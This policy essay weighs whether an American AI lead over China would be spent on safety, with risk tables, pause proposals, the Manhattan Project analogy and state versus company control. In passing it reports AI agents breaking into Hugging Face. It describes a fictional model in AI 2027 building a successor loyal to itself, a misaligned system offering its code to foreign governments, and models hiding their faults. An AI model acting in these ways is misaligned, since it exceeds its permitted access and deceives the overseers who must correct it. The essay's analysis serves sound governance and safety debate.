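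China matters most as a reason for refusing to slow down. Trump treats AI mainly as a contest with China. Mark Zuckerberg, who heads Meta, has called for action to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall and colleagues note. Amodei made a more careful version of the argument in an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese policy and technology. He said that if the two countries were equally advanced in AI, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate. He proposes to avoid this through export controls, which he has long supported.

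The United States could ease the competitive pressure on American developers without China's agreement by requiring them all to spend the same time on testing, so that none would be at a disadvantage to the others. Companies can't easily arrange this themselves, because rivals that agree to limit their output risk breaking competition law, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination would need the government's support. But the government has declined to impose a slowdown because of competition from China, which is months behind, and this helps keep the race between American companies going. The two governments have made a small start on cooperation. Around the time of a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

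## Whether a lead would be spent on safety

If a close race makes developers careless, one remedy is to get far ahead. Aschenbrenner recommends this in *The free world must prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He writes that a front-runner with a "healthy lead" could "cash in" part of it when safety required. It might hold back for six months during an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, meaning work on preventing misalignment. He thinks a two-year lead would give the United States time for this, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

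This is the best argument that seeking a lead makes misalignment less likely, and it works even if Americans are no more careful than anyone else. But it has four premises: the lead is real and the leader knows roughly how long it is, the leader sees the danger, safety work succeeds in the time available, and the leader slows down when it needs to.

### How far ahead the leader thinks it is

The best published Chinese models were about three months behind in December 2026, half the delay in Aschenbrenner's example. The United States would have to lengthen its lead before it could spend six months of it on safety.

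A leader would also have to measure its lead before using it for safety. Suppose its best guess is that it is six months ahead, but the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from one to eleven months. If it paused for five months, its rival would have a 40 percent chance of overtaking it. To keep that chance down to 10 percent, it could pause for only two months, so a cautious leader would leave most of its estimated lead unused.

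Companies find it hard to measure even their own progress. Kinniment and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. When METR assessed Anthropic, much of the evidence the company redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that outsiders can't see what is happening in AI companies. It proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. The figures on computing power would also show whether a company was really moving resources to safety.

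In November 2026, OpenAI published another measure, pretraining loss. It shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text before developers train it further for particular tasks, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at around 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A three-month lead therefore covers far more progress than it used to, but still gives researchers only three months to study the results.

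The measure doesn't show who is ahead, because each company tests its models on its own private code. Davidmanheim (2026) also points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their loss per piece and makes them look more advanced on this scale.

### Whether the leader sees the danger

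Senior people at the leading companies see the risk of misaligned AI. According to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026), Pachocki of OpenAI called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, on the same day that the company reported 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that AI must not improve itself without human oversight, because of uncertainty about alignment.

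Aschenbrenner expects the American government to be in charge, and Rendall and colleagues say he assumed it would treat safety as an important goal. They object that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

Even a worried leader might not recognise when to stop. *Situational Awareness* imagines a project whose leaders consider delaying their next model by three months, because the alignment tests look ambiguous and the model might go wrong. Then they learn that China has stolen their current model and is racing ahead with it. Aschenbrenner isn't sure that a government project would handle this well. Success could also make leaders complacent, as Rendall and colleagues think decades without nuclear war have done. After ten models had behaved well, few people would want to give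 up a lead to study the eleventh, even though it would probably be better than the others at hiding its faults.

### Whether the time would be enough

How much a lead helps depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, nobody needs much of a lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety costs so little that it may not slow the United States down at all. If alignment is very hard, no lead the United States could plausibly win would be long enough. Lifland, who expects the work to take many years, does not think that using AI to speed up safety research would reduce this to a year or two. Using a lead for safety work makes the most difference between these extremes, where several more months could be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

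Amodei takes the middle view. He wants an extra year or two, but he thinks the timing matters. Slowing down in 2023, he writes, would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a leader should keep its lead until it has models worth studying, and then use it to slow down. But AI will be advancing fastest at that point, and pausing will seem to give up the most progress.

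AI might do much of the safety research itself. Anthropic has tested this with teams of AI agents. Its *automated alignment researchers* reports that the agents' best method at first brought no statistically significant improvement when the company applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. In results from August 2026, newer agents found ways to reduce ten common faults, including deception and flattery, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Within six hours, the agents beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to come up with one. The agents could improve their methods by trial and error because tests can score these faults. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is hiding a goal, so agents cannot work on that problem in the same way.

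The same agents would also speed up work on making AI more powerful. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* argues that they would speed it up much more than they would alignment research. Suppose that AI makes capability research five times as fast and alignment research only twice as fast. Each month would bring five months' worth of new capabilities but only two months' worth of alignment research. For alignment research to catch up, the leader would have to pause capability work for a month and a half after each month of it. If its rival never paused, the leader would use up a six-month lead after four months of capability work.

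In a 2024 analysis, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke (a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*) compared the pursuit of a lead with two alternatives. They call the pursuit "strategic advantage" and take it to mean that the United States or an alliance nationalises its AI companies, at least in effect, and races to build aligned AI first. The alternatives are cooperative development, in which regulated companies build AI and defences against its misuse, and a global moratorium. The best choice depends on how hard alignment is and how soon AI will be able to replace a skilled remote worker:

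| Difficulty of alignment | Less than 5 years away | 5 to 20 years away | More than 20 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperation with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperation |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperation |

Seeking a lead looks best when AI is coming soon and alignment is not too hard. If AI is decades away, an early race provokes rivals without securing an advantage. If alignment is nearly impossible, Martin and colleagues call the competition a "suicide race", because it no longer matters who wins. They also lean towards a moratorium when AI is extremely close, even if alignment is fairly easy, since the world would have no time to prepare for misuse.

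The table reflects their judgement rather than a calculation. They assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, and they say that anyone who expects the pursuit of a lead to cause a global conflict should rate that strategy lower. They consider it the riskiest of the three in itself and the hardest to abandon. They also warn that if alignment proved harder than expected, the project would face intense pressure to cut corners exactly when it needed to use its lead.

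### Whether the leader would slow down

OpenAI's chief executive and its president wrote in a November essay that the company had stopped training and evaluating its top models for a time in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports this and notes that the essay names no outsider who checked. This pause and Anthropic's training delays are the best evidence that a leading developer will give up time for safety. But OpenAI stopped soon after its own agents attacked another company, and a leader without such an embarrassment might find it harder to justify a pause.

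Pachocki wants companies to agree in advance not to train a model below a certain loss until they have reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning. This would leave less to the judgement of executives who have a rival close behind them. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. If companies could not improve the earlier stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path".

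*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further objection from Anthropic, that companies could use the pause to find better training methods and then leap ahead as soon as it ended. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that companies could game the limit. For example, a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text less well but could still be extremely capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support the limit but prefer other ways of slowing down. A leader could obey such a rule and still advance quickly, in which case the pause would give safety researchers little chance to catch up.

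### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb project shows what one front-runner did when its rival dropped out. The United States and Britain had started work on the bomb largely because they feared Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. The papers showed that Germany, the only country the Americans had been racing, had no bomb and was years behind them.

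The staff of the Los Alamos laboratory sped up their work on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, later testified that they never worked harder to save time than in that period. By then the government wanted the bomb for the war against Japan, and President Truman wanted a test before he met Stalin at Potsdam. The test took place on 16 July, the day before the conference opened. The army did not warn the people who lived nearby, and fallout reached some of them.

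Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned there would be no German bomb, he asked to leave, and was gone by the end of 1944. He is usually described as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds. In an essay published in 1985, he recalled why others stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. If an AI project's rival fell far behind, the project would also have staff who wanted to finish and officials who had found other uses for its work.

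The physicists handled Edward Teller's worry about igniting the atmosphere more carefully. Oppenheimer went to see Arthur Compton about it, and Hans Bethe soon found the errors in Teller's assumptions. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. Later calculations showed that burning air would lose energy faster than the nuclear reactions could supply it. But the fullest report is dated August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and it still called further work "highly desirable".

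These checks hardly delayed the project, because a few people could do them on paper while everyone else kept working. The answer was also reassuring. So the episode doesn't show whether the project's leaders would have accepted a six-month delay if the calculations had stayed ambiguous, as the results of alignment tests may.

This history is limited evidence, since the United States was at war with Japan and a government at peace would have less reason to hurry. But the years after the war do not help Aschenbrenner's case much either. He cites nuclear weapons as proof that a leader can use its position to impose safety rules on the world. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in June 1946, but it kept its own bombs in the meantime and tested two more in the Pacific that July. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and the four-year American monopoly ended without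 an agreement between the two rivals. Countries did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1968, when five already had the bomb.

American officials still treat the Manhattan Project as an example to follow. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such analogies are misguiding AI policy. She cites two experts who point out that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of an AI model that anyone can use and improve. AI models also earn money, which gives companies a reason to keep developing them that the makers of the bomb did not have.

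### Two endings to one race

In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its Chinese rival when its researchers find signs that its best model is misaligned. A committee of executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model or give up some of the lead to work on safety.

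In one ending, they carry on because China is so close behind. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they shut the model down, bring in outside researchers and build a safer system whose reasoning people can read. To stay ahead while they do this, they take over the computing power of other American companies. They end up controlling a superintelligence, which negotiates a settlement with China's.

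The lead, the rival and the warning signs are the same in both endings, so a lead of a few months lets the committee pause but doesn't determine whether it will. The pause works in the story because the writers decided that alignment could be solved in the time available, so the story doesn't show that a pause of that length would work in reality. They describe the ending with the pause as muddling through with some luck, and don't recommend it as a plan. That ending also leaves a very small group of people with enormous power. Rendall and colleagues fear something similar, that an American monopoly on superintelligence could create a dictator at home.

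### What a longer lead does to rivals

A longer lead gives the leader more time for safety, but it also gives a rival that fears for its survival more reason to attack. Aschenbrenner recognises this and expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes at the start, because countries that are behind will want to disable the leader's data centres before its lead becomes permanent. He proposes offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. But China would be most tempted to attack while it could still prevent that victory, and this period would be ending by the time of the offer. Rendall and colleagues say he seems to assume that China would let the period pass without starting a preventive war.

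An invented example illustrates how the two risks trade off. Suppose that with no lead, the chance of a disaster from misaligned AI (m) is 40 percent and the chance of war (w) is 2 percent. With a 12-month lead that the leader is willing to spend entirely on safety, m falls to 10 percent, while w rises to 20 percent if rivals are fairly calm and 38 percent if they are easily alarmed. Assume also that each risk changes linearly with the length of the lead and that the two risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − (1 − m)(1 − w).

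| Lead | Risk of misalignment | Risk of war, calm rivals | Either disaster | Risk of war, alarmed rivals | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 40% | 2% | 41% | 2% | 41% |
| 3 months | 32.5% | 6.5% | 37% | 11% | 40% |
| 6 months | 25% | 11% | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| 9 months | 17.5% | 15.5% | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| 12 months | 10% | 20% | 28% | 38% | 44% |

The longest lead is the safest when rivals are calm, but when they are alarmed, the safest lead is a little over four months, and even that is barely safer than no lead. A 12-month lead reduces the total risk only if the risk of war stays below about 35 percent.

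These figures assume that the leader spends its lead on safety. If it wins a 12-month lead but keeps racing, the risk of misalignment stays at 40 percent and the risk of war rises. Even with calm rivals, the chance of at least one disaster would then be 52 percent, compared with 41 percent with no lead. If rivals are calm, seeking the lead is worthwhile only if the leader is at least 45 percent likely to spend it on safety. If they are alarmed, it isn't worthwhile even if the leader is certain to do so.

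The example counts a war and a loss of control as equally bad. Someone who thinks misaligned AI would kill everyone, while a war might destroy only a few data centres, would accept a higher risk of war to prevent a loss of control. The straight lines are also a simplification. A rival might be unworried by a lead of six months but panic at seven, if that is when it stops believing it can catch up.

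A leader that openly paused would shorten its lead and give its rivals less to fear, so in principle a pause could reduce the risk of war as well as the risk of misaligned AI. But the rivals would have to be able to see the pause, and a government that hid its best models to protect them from theft would struggle to prove that it had stopped improving them.

### How one disaster could cause the other

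The two dangers would probably not be independent, but with calm rivals, a 12-month lead reduces the chance of at least one disaster however they are related. That chance ranges from 20 percent, if misalignment only occurs in futures that also bring war, to 30 percent, if the two never happen together, compared with 40 to 42 percent with no lead. With alarmed rivals, the range is 38 to 48 percent, so the connection between the dangers could decide whether a long lead helps or harms.

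A war could use up the time a lead was supposed to provide. Generals whose country was under attack would want the newest AI for cyber defence and targeting immediately, and few political leaders would hold it back for another round of tests. Suppose war made the leading country as hasty as it would be with no lead, raising its risk of misalignment in wartime from 10 to 40 percent. With calm rivals, the overall risk of misalignment would rise from 10 to 16 percent, and the chance of both war and misalignment from 2 to 8 percent. Even a war that destroyed data centres on both sides might leave each government with copies of its models and a much stronger reason to use them.

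Conversely, an AI accident could look like an attack. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing would have seen an intrusion by American software running on American computers, and would have had little reason to believe that nobody had ordered it. A misaligned system might even look for foreign help. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, who suggested in 2016 that such a system could send copies of its code to other governments and offer to help them dominate the world. The government that lost the system would probably suspect theft and might retaliate.

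Even an accident short of a catastrophe could lead to war. If a leader's AI agents caused one serious incident abroad each year, and each had a 2 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of war from these incidents alone would be almost 10 percent over five years. The incident hotline between Washington and Beijing, which Amodei has welcomed, could lower that chance, but only if each government believed the other's account of what its AI had done.

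## How government or company control changes the risk of war

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as "high" if the United States starts a national AI project and "mid" if it leaves AI to lightly regulated companies. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as "high" in both cases. If these ratings are right, Washington could make war less likely by staying out of AI development, without making misalignment any worse. But the ratings are judgements that aren't based on measurements, and the scale has only three steps (low, mid and high), so the size of the difference between "mid" and "high" is unknown.

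The comparison also changes two things at once. In the national project, the government takes charge of AI development and seeks control over AI worldwide. In the other scenario, "Light-Touch", company executives are in charge and Washington gives no overt sign that it wants to disempower China. Barnett and Scher also consider companies that do pursue a decisive advantage. They expect "similar risks" to those of a national project, including war. Sorting the cases by ownership and aim leaves one gap:

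| | Seeks a decisive lead | Does not seek one |
|---|---|---|
| Government in charge | National project: high risk of war | No rating |
| Companies in charge | "Similar risks" to a national project | Light-Touch: middling risk of war |

If they are right about companies that seek a decisive lead, most of the difference between "high" and "mid" comes from that aim. Ownership could still matter in several ways, some of which favour state control.

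### What a rival can see

A national project would alarm other countries, which might see it as a Manhattan Project for AI. The government might even call it one. If companies carry on as usual, China has less reason to race or to sabotage them. Public funding could also lead Chinese officials to take superintelligence more seriously. They can dismiss an executive's talk of it as salesmanship, but that gets harder once Congress is spending trillions of dollars to build it.

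A government, however, can signal peaceful aims and commit to them. In 1958, President Eisenhower and Congress put much of the American space programme under a new civilian agency, NASA, and in 1963 President Kennedy suggested that Americans and Soviets go to the moon together. A government AI project could also be civilian, with published limits on its use. Companies cannot reassure a rival in this way. When Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", the Chinese government has to guess whether the US government agrees with him, and no official can retract the remark. But a peaceful signal works only if the project's aims really are limited, so it would do little to reassure rivals about the projects that Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission proposed.

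A government would probably also classify much of what companies now make public. Companies sell their models, so Chinese analysts can test them, and publicly traded companies have to report on their business and its risks. Without that information, China would be more likely to misjudge the American lead. Barnett and Scher say secrecy might instead prevent a war by keeping China unaware of the project, but a project of that size would be hard to hide.

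A state could choose to be more open than companies, which have secrets to keep from each other as well as from China. The state could let inspectors visit a handful of sites. But a government that wanted a decisive lead would have little reason to be open with a rival.

### Sabotage, bargains and accidents

State control would probably bring better security, with the drawback that a rival that cannot steal models has more reason to attack.

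State ownership would also turn an attack on an AI developer into an attack on the government. Barnett and Scher ask whether states have ever sabotaged private companies, and North Korea did so in 2014, when its hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The United States responded with sanctions. A country that sabotaged a Pentagon laboratory would have to expect a harsher response. State ownership may therefore deter small attacks but make each one more likely to lead to war. For example, ten attacks on companies, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to war, carry about the same total risk as two attacks on a government project with a 5 percent chance each. Private ownership also offers less protection once a company works for the armed forces, as Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres showed.

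The best argument for state control is that it makes agreements easier to carry out. Only governments can make treaties, and a president can order a single project to slow down. Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, concede that halting American development might be simpler if such a project had already absorbed the companies. If five companies each had an independent 95 percent chance of keeping to an agreed limit, there would be only a 77 percent chance that all five kept to it.

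However, the same control would let a president abandon the agreement overnight, and a classified project could break it in secret. Companies would find it harder to work together to deceive a rival, because their staff talk to reporters and move between employers. State control should therefore help most with modest agreements, such as a temporary pause or common rules for testing. It would not solve the commitment problem that comes with a decisive advantage.

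The best argument for leaving companies in charge is that a state is less likely to be blamed for their accidents. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the world could see that a company was at fault. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do, but not for the acts of a private company unless the state directs or controls them. If the agents had come from a government laboratory, the United States would have been responsible for what they did, and Beijing would have been even less likely to believe that the break-in was an accident.

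Private ownership does not fully protect the American government from blame. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame for AI that may slip out of control?"), a commentary on the website of Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Zhong (钟, 2026) criticises the United States for letting the market lead and paying little attention to safety, and calls the Hugging Face incident an example of the result. But an accusation of negligence is far less dangerous than an accusation of attack.

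One advantage of state control would be a faster warning after an accident. According to Zhong, OpenAI came forward a few days after the break-in. If its agents had shut down a Chinese power network, a few days might have been too long. Officials who ran the project themselves could warn Beijing as soon as they knew.

### Allies

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both want America's allies to take part. Barnett and Scher list ways in which a national project could bring other countries in, from offering them access to its AI to threatening them with sanctions. A coalition of governments that pooled their AI would look to Beijing like a military alliance against China, which a company with customers in London and Tokyo would not.

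Allies can also restrain each other. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner takes as a model, neither Britain nor the United States could use the atomic bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. A rival might trust a promise more if several governments had to agree to break it. The precedent is not very encouraging, since Britain gave up its veto in 1948, when it badly needed American aid. But allies have even less say when companies are in control. Foreign governments and firms are then only customers, and the US government can have them cut off, as it did with some of Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026.

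### Whether a rival would see the difference

Most of these effects depend on a rival treating ownership as evidence of what the United States intends. Suppose Chinese analysts initially see a 30 percent chance that Washington wants a decisive lead. They believe a government with this aim would have a 50 percent chance of running a national project rather than relying on companies, while a government without it would have only a 20 percent chance. Seeing a national project should then raise their estimate to 52 percent, and seeing companies in charge should lower it to 21 percent.

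Now suppose Washington has announced that it is in a race and intends to win, so that the analysts start at 90 percent. A national project would raise their estimate to 96 percent, and company control would lower it only to 85 percent. Ownership therefore affects the estimate much less once a country has declared its intentions than while they are unclear, when it matters a good deal.

### The United States in 2026

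The American government does not run the most advanced AI development, but it has declared that it is in a race. A federal website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens with "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The site's main scientific programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. It brings together 15 federal agencies, industry, universities and the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on scientific problems using AI. Those laboratories include Los Alamos, which still designs nuclear weapons, so a suspicious reader could mistake the programme for a weapons programme.

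The name "Super Intelligence" makes the government's aims sound more radical than they may be. On 29 September 2026, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications and policy documents and on government websites. The order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so the official term covers any AI, including a customer-service chatbot, and not just superintelligence in the usual sense. A foreign official who reads that America intends to win the race for "Super Intelligence" cannot easily tell which meaning the White House has in mind.

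Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. He also runs wider domestic discussions of technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The Force has no soldiers or laboratories of its own, and it will consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But putting an intelligence chief in charge could make it look threatening to other countries. Its name could do the same, because one Chinese translation uses the word *budui*, which normally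 means a military unit.

The government has left most decisions about AI to the companies. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress not to create a new AI regulator, and to stop states from passing laws that conflict with a "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". In June, Trump signed an order that only asks companies to submit powerful new models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. He had postponed an earlier version in May because he did not want to hinder the American lead. The historian Niall Ferguson recounts these events in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026). He sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. He calls for arms control like that of the 1960s, and thinks that less rivalry between the superpowers would also make the companies behave better.

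The government may also become a part-owner of AI companies. In June, Trump said it might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that this would make the public partners in the AI revolution (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In a Chinese survey of AI around the world, Zhou (周, 2026, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*) writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading companies to discuss handing over about 5 percent of their shares. A stake of that size would not give the government control.

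The American armed forces buy AI from private companies and sometimes clash with them over how it may be used. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Zhou considers this dispute alongside foreign reports that American forces used generative AI to choose targets in Iran, and sees a deep contradiction within the American government over who controls AI. A company's right to refuse, which a state laboratory lacks, could in principle reassure a rival, but Beijing could hardly rely on it because the Pentagon punished the company that refused and can buy from others.

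The United States is well short of a national project in terms of ownership, since the state only buys from the companies and sets a few rules on access. Its declared aim of "global AI dominance" is harder to classify. The phrase sounds like a bid for a decisive lead, but the goals on the federal website are mainly to have the largest "ecosystem", set standards and export American technology to allies. Those goals would equally fit a country that wanted to sell the most chips and software.

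### How Chinese writers see it

The Chinese commentator Mei (梅, 2026) thinks the line between companies and the state is fading. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"), Mei argues that the new name and the Force turn AI from commercial innovation into a project of national strategy. Companies adopted the new term within days. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, for instance, began to call data centres "Super Intelligence factories". Mei thinks the companies hope for lighter regulation, more resources and a more predictable future, and describes their relationship with the state as symbiotic.

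The Force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff, and draws its members from intelligence, trade control, defence research and government administration. Mei compares it to the Chinese government's leading groups, which start from a national task and then assign agencies to it. This suggests that a Chinese observer may conclude that the American state is in charge even without seeing a government laboratory. Private companies develop AI in China too, and few Americans take that as proof that the Party is not involved.

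Mei nevertheless does not predict a war, but expects the United States to hold back China's development while the two countries work together against shared risks. Mei also offers a less threatening explanation for the new name. By reserving "superintelligence" for future dangers, the Trump administration can argue that today's industry needs no strict rules. On this reading, the name is aimed mostly at American voters and is meant to protect companies from regulation.

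The most authoritative Chinese statement appeared in Qiushi on 16 November. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could produce AI with unintended goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on LessWrong, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

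Qing Yuan blames "certain countries" for treating AI as a matter of national security, imposing repeated export controls and forming exclusive groups outside the United Nations. According to the essay, these policies have destroyed trust between the great powers and stalled cooperation on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay does not name the United States, but nearly all readers would assume it is the country meant.

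None of these complaints is about who owns the laboratories. Export controls and clubs are government policies, and Washington has pursued them while leaving AI development to companies. A national project might add to Chinese fears, but forgoing one would not resolve any of these complaints. The essay is also a public argument that serves China's interests, since China would like to buy better chips. In private, China's leaders may say something quite different about an American attack, or about attacking first.

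### Whether China is racing

People who argue that the United States should race to superintelligence assume that China would otherwise win. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese government drive to reach superintelligence first, and that talk of such a race could start one. An opinion piece from the Daily Caller News Foundation similarly claims that neither the White House nor the Politburo believes in superintelligence the way AI executives do. It compares the idea that China wants superintelligence to the domino theory, the mistaken belief that helped draw the United States into the Vietnam War.

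*Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view. It argues that China's commitments to the race show that Beijing understands the power a superintelligence would bring, and that China and Russia would therefore see an American-controlled superintelligence as a threat to their existence that they must prevent, whatever the consequences. Both the post and the opinion piece infer leaders' beliefs from governments' public actions, which are consistent with more than one belief.

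Chinese companies are competing with American ones. Zhou describes three of them catching up together in the summer of 2026 with models that anyone can download, at a fraction of the price of American models. That shows ambition and engineering skill, but a government seeking a decisive lead would have good reason to keep its best models secret. China's lack of computing power also makes it harder to build superintelligence quickly and in secret.

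The essay in Qiushi weakens the claim that Beijing regards AI as an ordinary technology, because officials who have read it at least know of the idea that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. But the essay is evidence of fear, and it contains no plan to build a superintelligence first.

If China isn't racing, the United States has less need to race, but China might still not tolerate an American bid for dominance. A country that believed in superintelligence and had no serious programme of its own would have the strongest reason to stop someone else's, because it could not hope to win. Only if it dismissed the idea would it have no reason to attack a company or a national project.

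### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping have so far dealt with AI mainly as a source of accidents. At the White House in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. There was a small disagreement over the dialogue's name. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the American one refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" while the Chinese one refers to an "AI Dialogue". The White House had said the two leaders agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If the two governments cannot agree on a term for the technology, they will have trouble defining which incidents to report.

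In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both governments depend on companies to do this. The next incident will probably start inside a company, and American officials can tell Beijing only what they know. A national project would remove the delay between a company discovering an incident and the government learning of it. A law requiring companies to report serious incidents to the government within hours would do the same without a state takeover.

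Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry reported that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control. Its account describes no specific mechanism, and Trump told the summit that he opposed global rules that could stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

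A promise to keep people involved would reduce the danger of a war that starts by machine error, but not the danger of a deliberate preventive attack, which human leaders would order. The promise is also hard to check, because an inspector cannot tell from looking at a drone whether a person will approve its targets.

The talks leave out controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department tightened three days before the meeting. The tighter controls also cover chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. The two leaders held hands and hugged in front of the cameras, but their disputes over chips and export controls remained, as Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes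 linger*. Analysts quickly called the improvement in relations fragile, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

After the summit, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (求是网, 2026), an article on Qiushi's website, suggested building trust by starting with easier subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. It also repeats the Chinese demand that no country put its own security above that of others. Small projects might help officials get to know each other before a crisis, but they would not address the main source of Chinese fear if Washington kept seeking a lead that China could never close. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

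### Ownership and aim

In the bargaining model, a nuclear power has reason to risk war only if it fears for its survival. That fear depends on its rival's aim. If Beijing believed that the United States wanted to disarm it and would soon be able to, it would matter little whether the Pentagon owned the disarming system or could command the company that did. A government's aim also determines whether it has reason to hide its progress, and whether its allies look like trading partners or a hostile bloc.

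Ownership mainly affects how well a government can manage the danger. State control makes it easier to slow development, carry out an agreement and report an accident quickly. Company control makes an accident easier to forgive and sabotage less likely to lead to war. Laws on reporting, security and testing could give a government many of the benefits of state control while leaving the companies private.

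A government that took over AI companies only to protect their models would also gain the means to seek dominance, and its rivals could not be sure that the next president would not use them. This is a reason to think a national project is more dangerous than private development, even if its aims are modest at first. The reason is weaker if the government has already announced a race.

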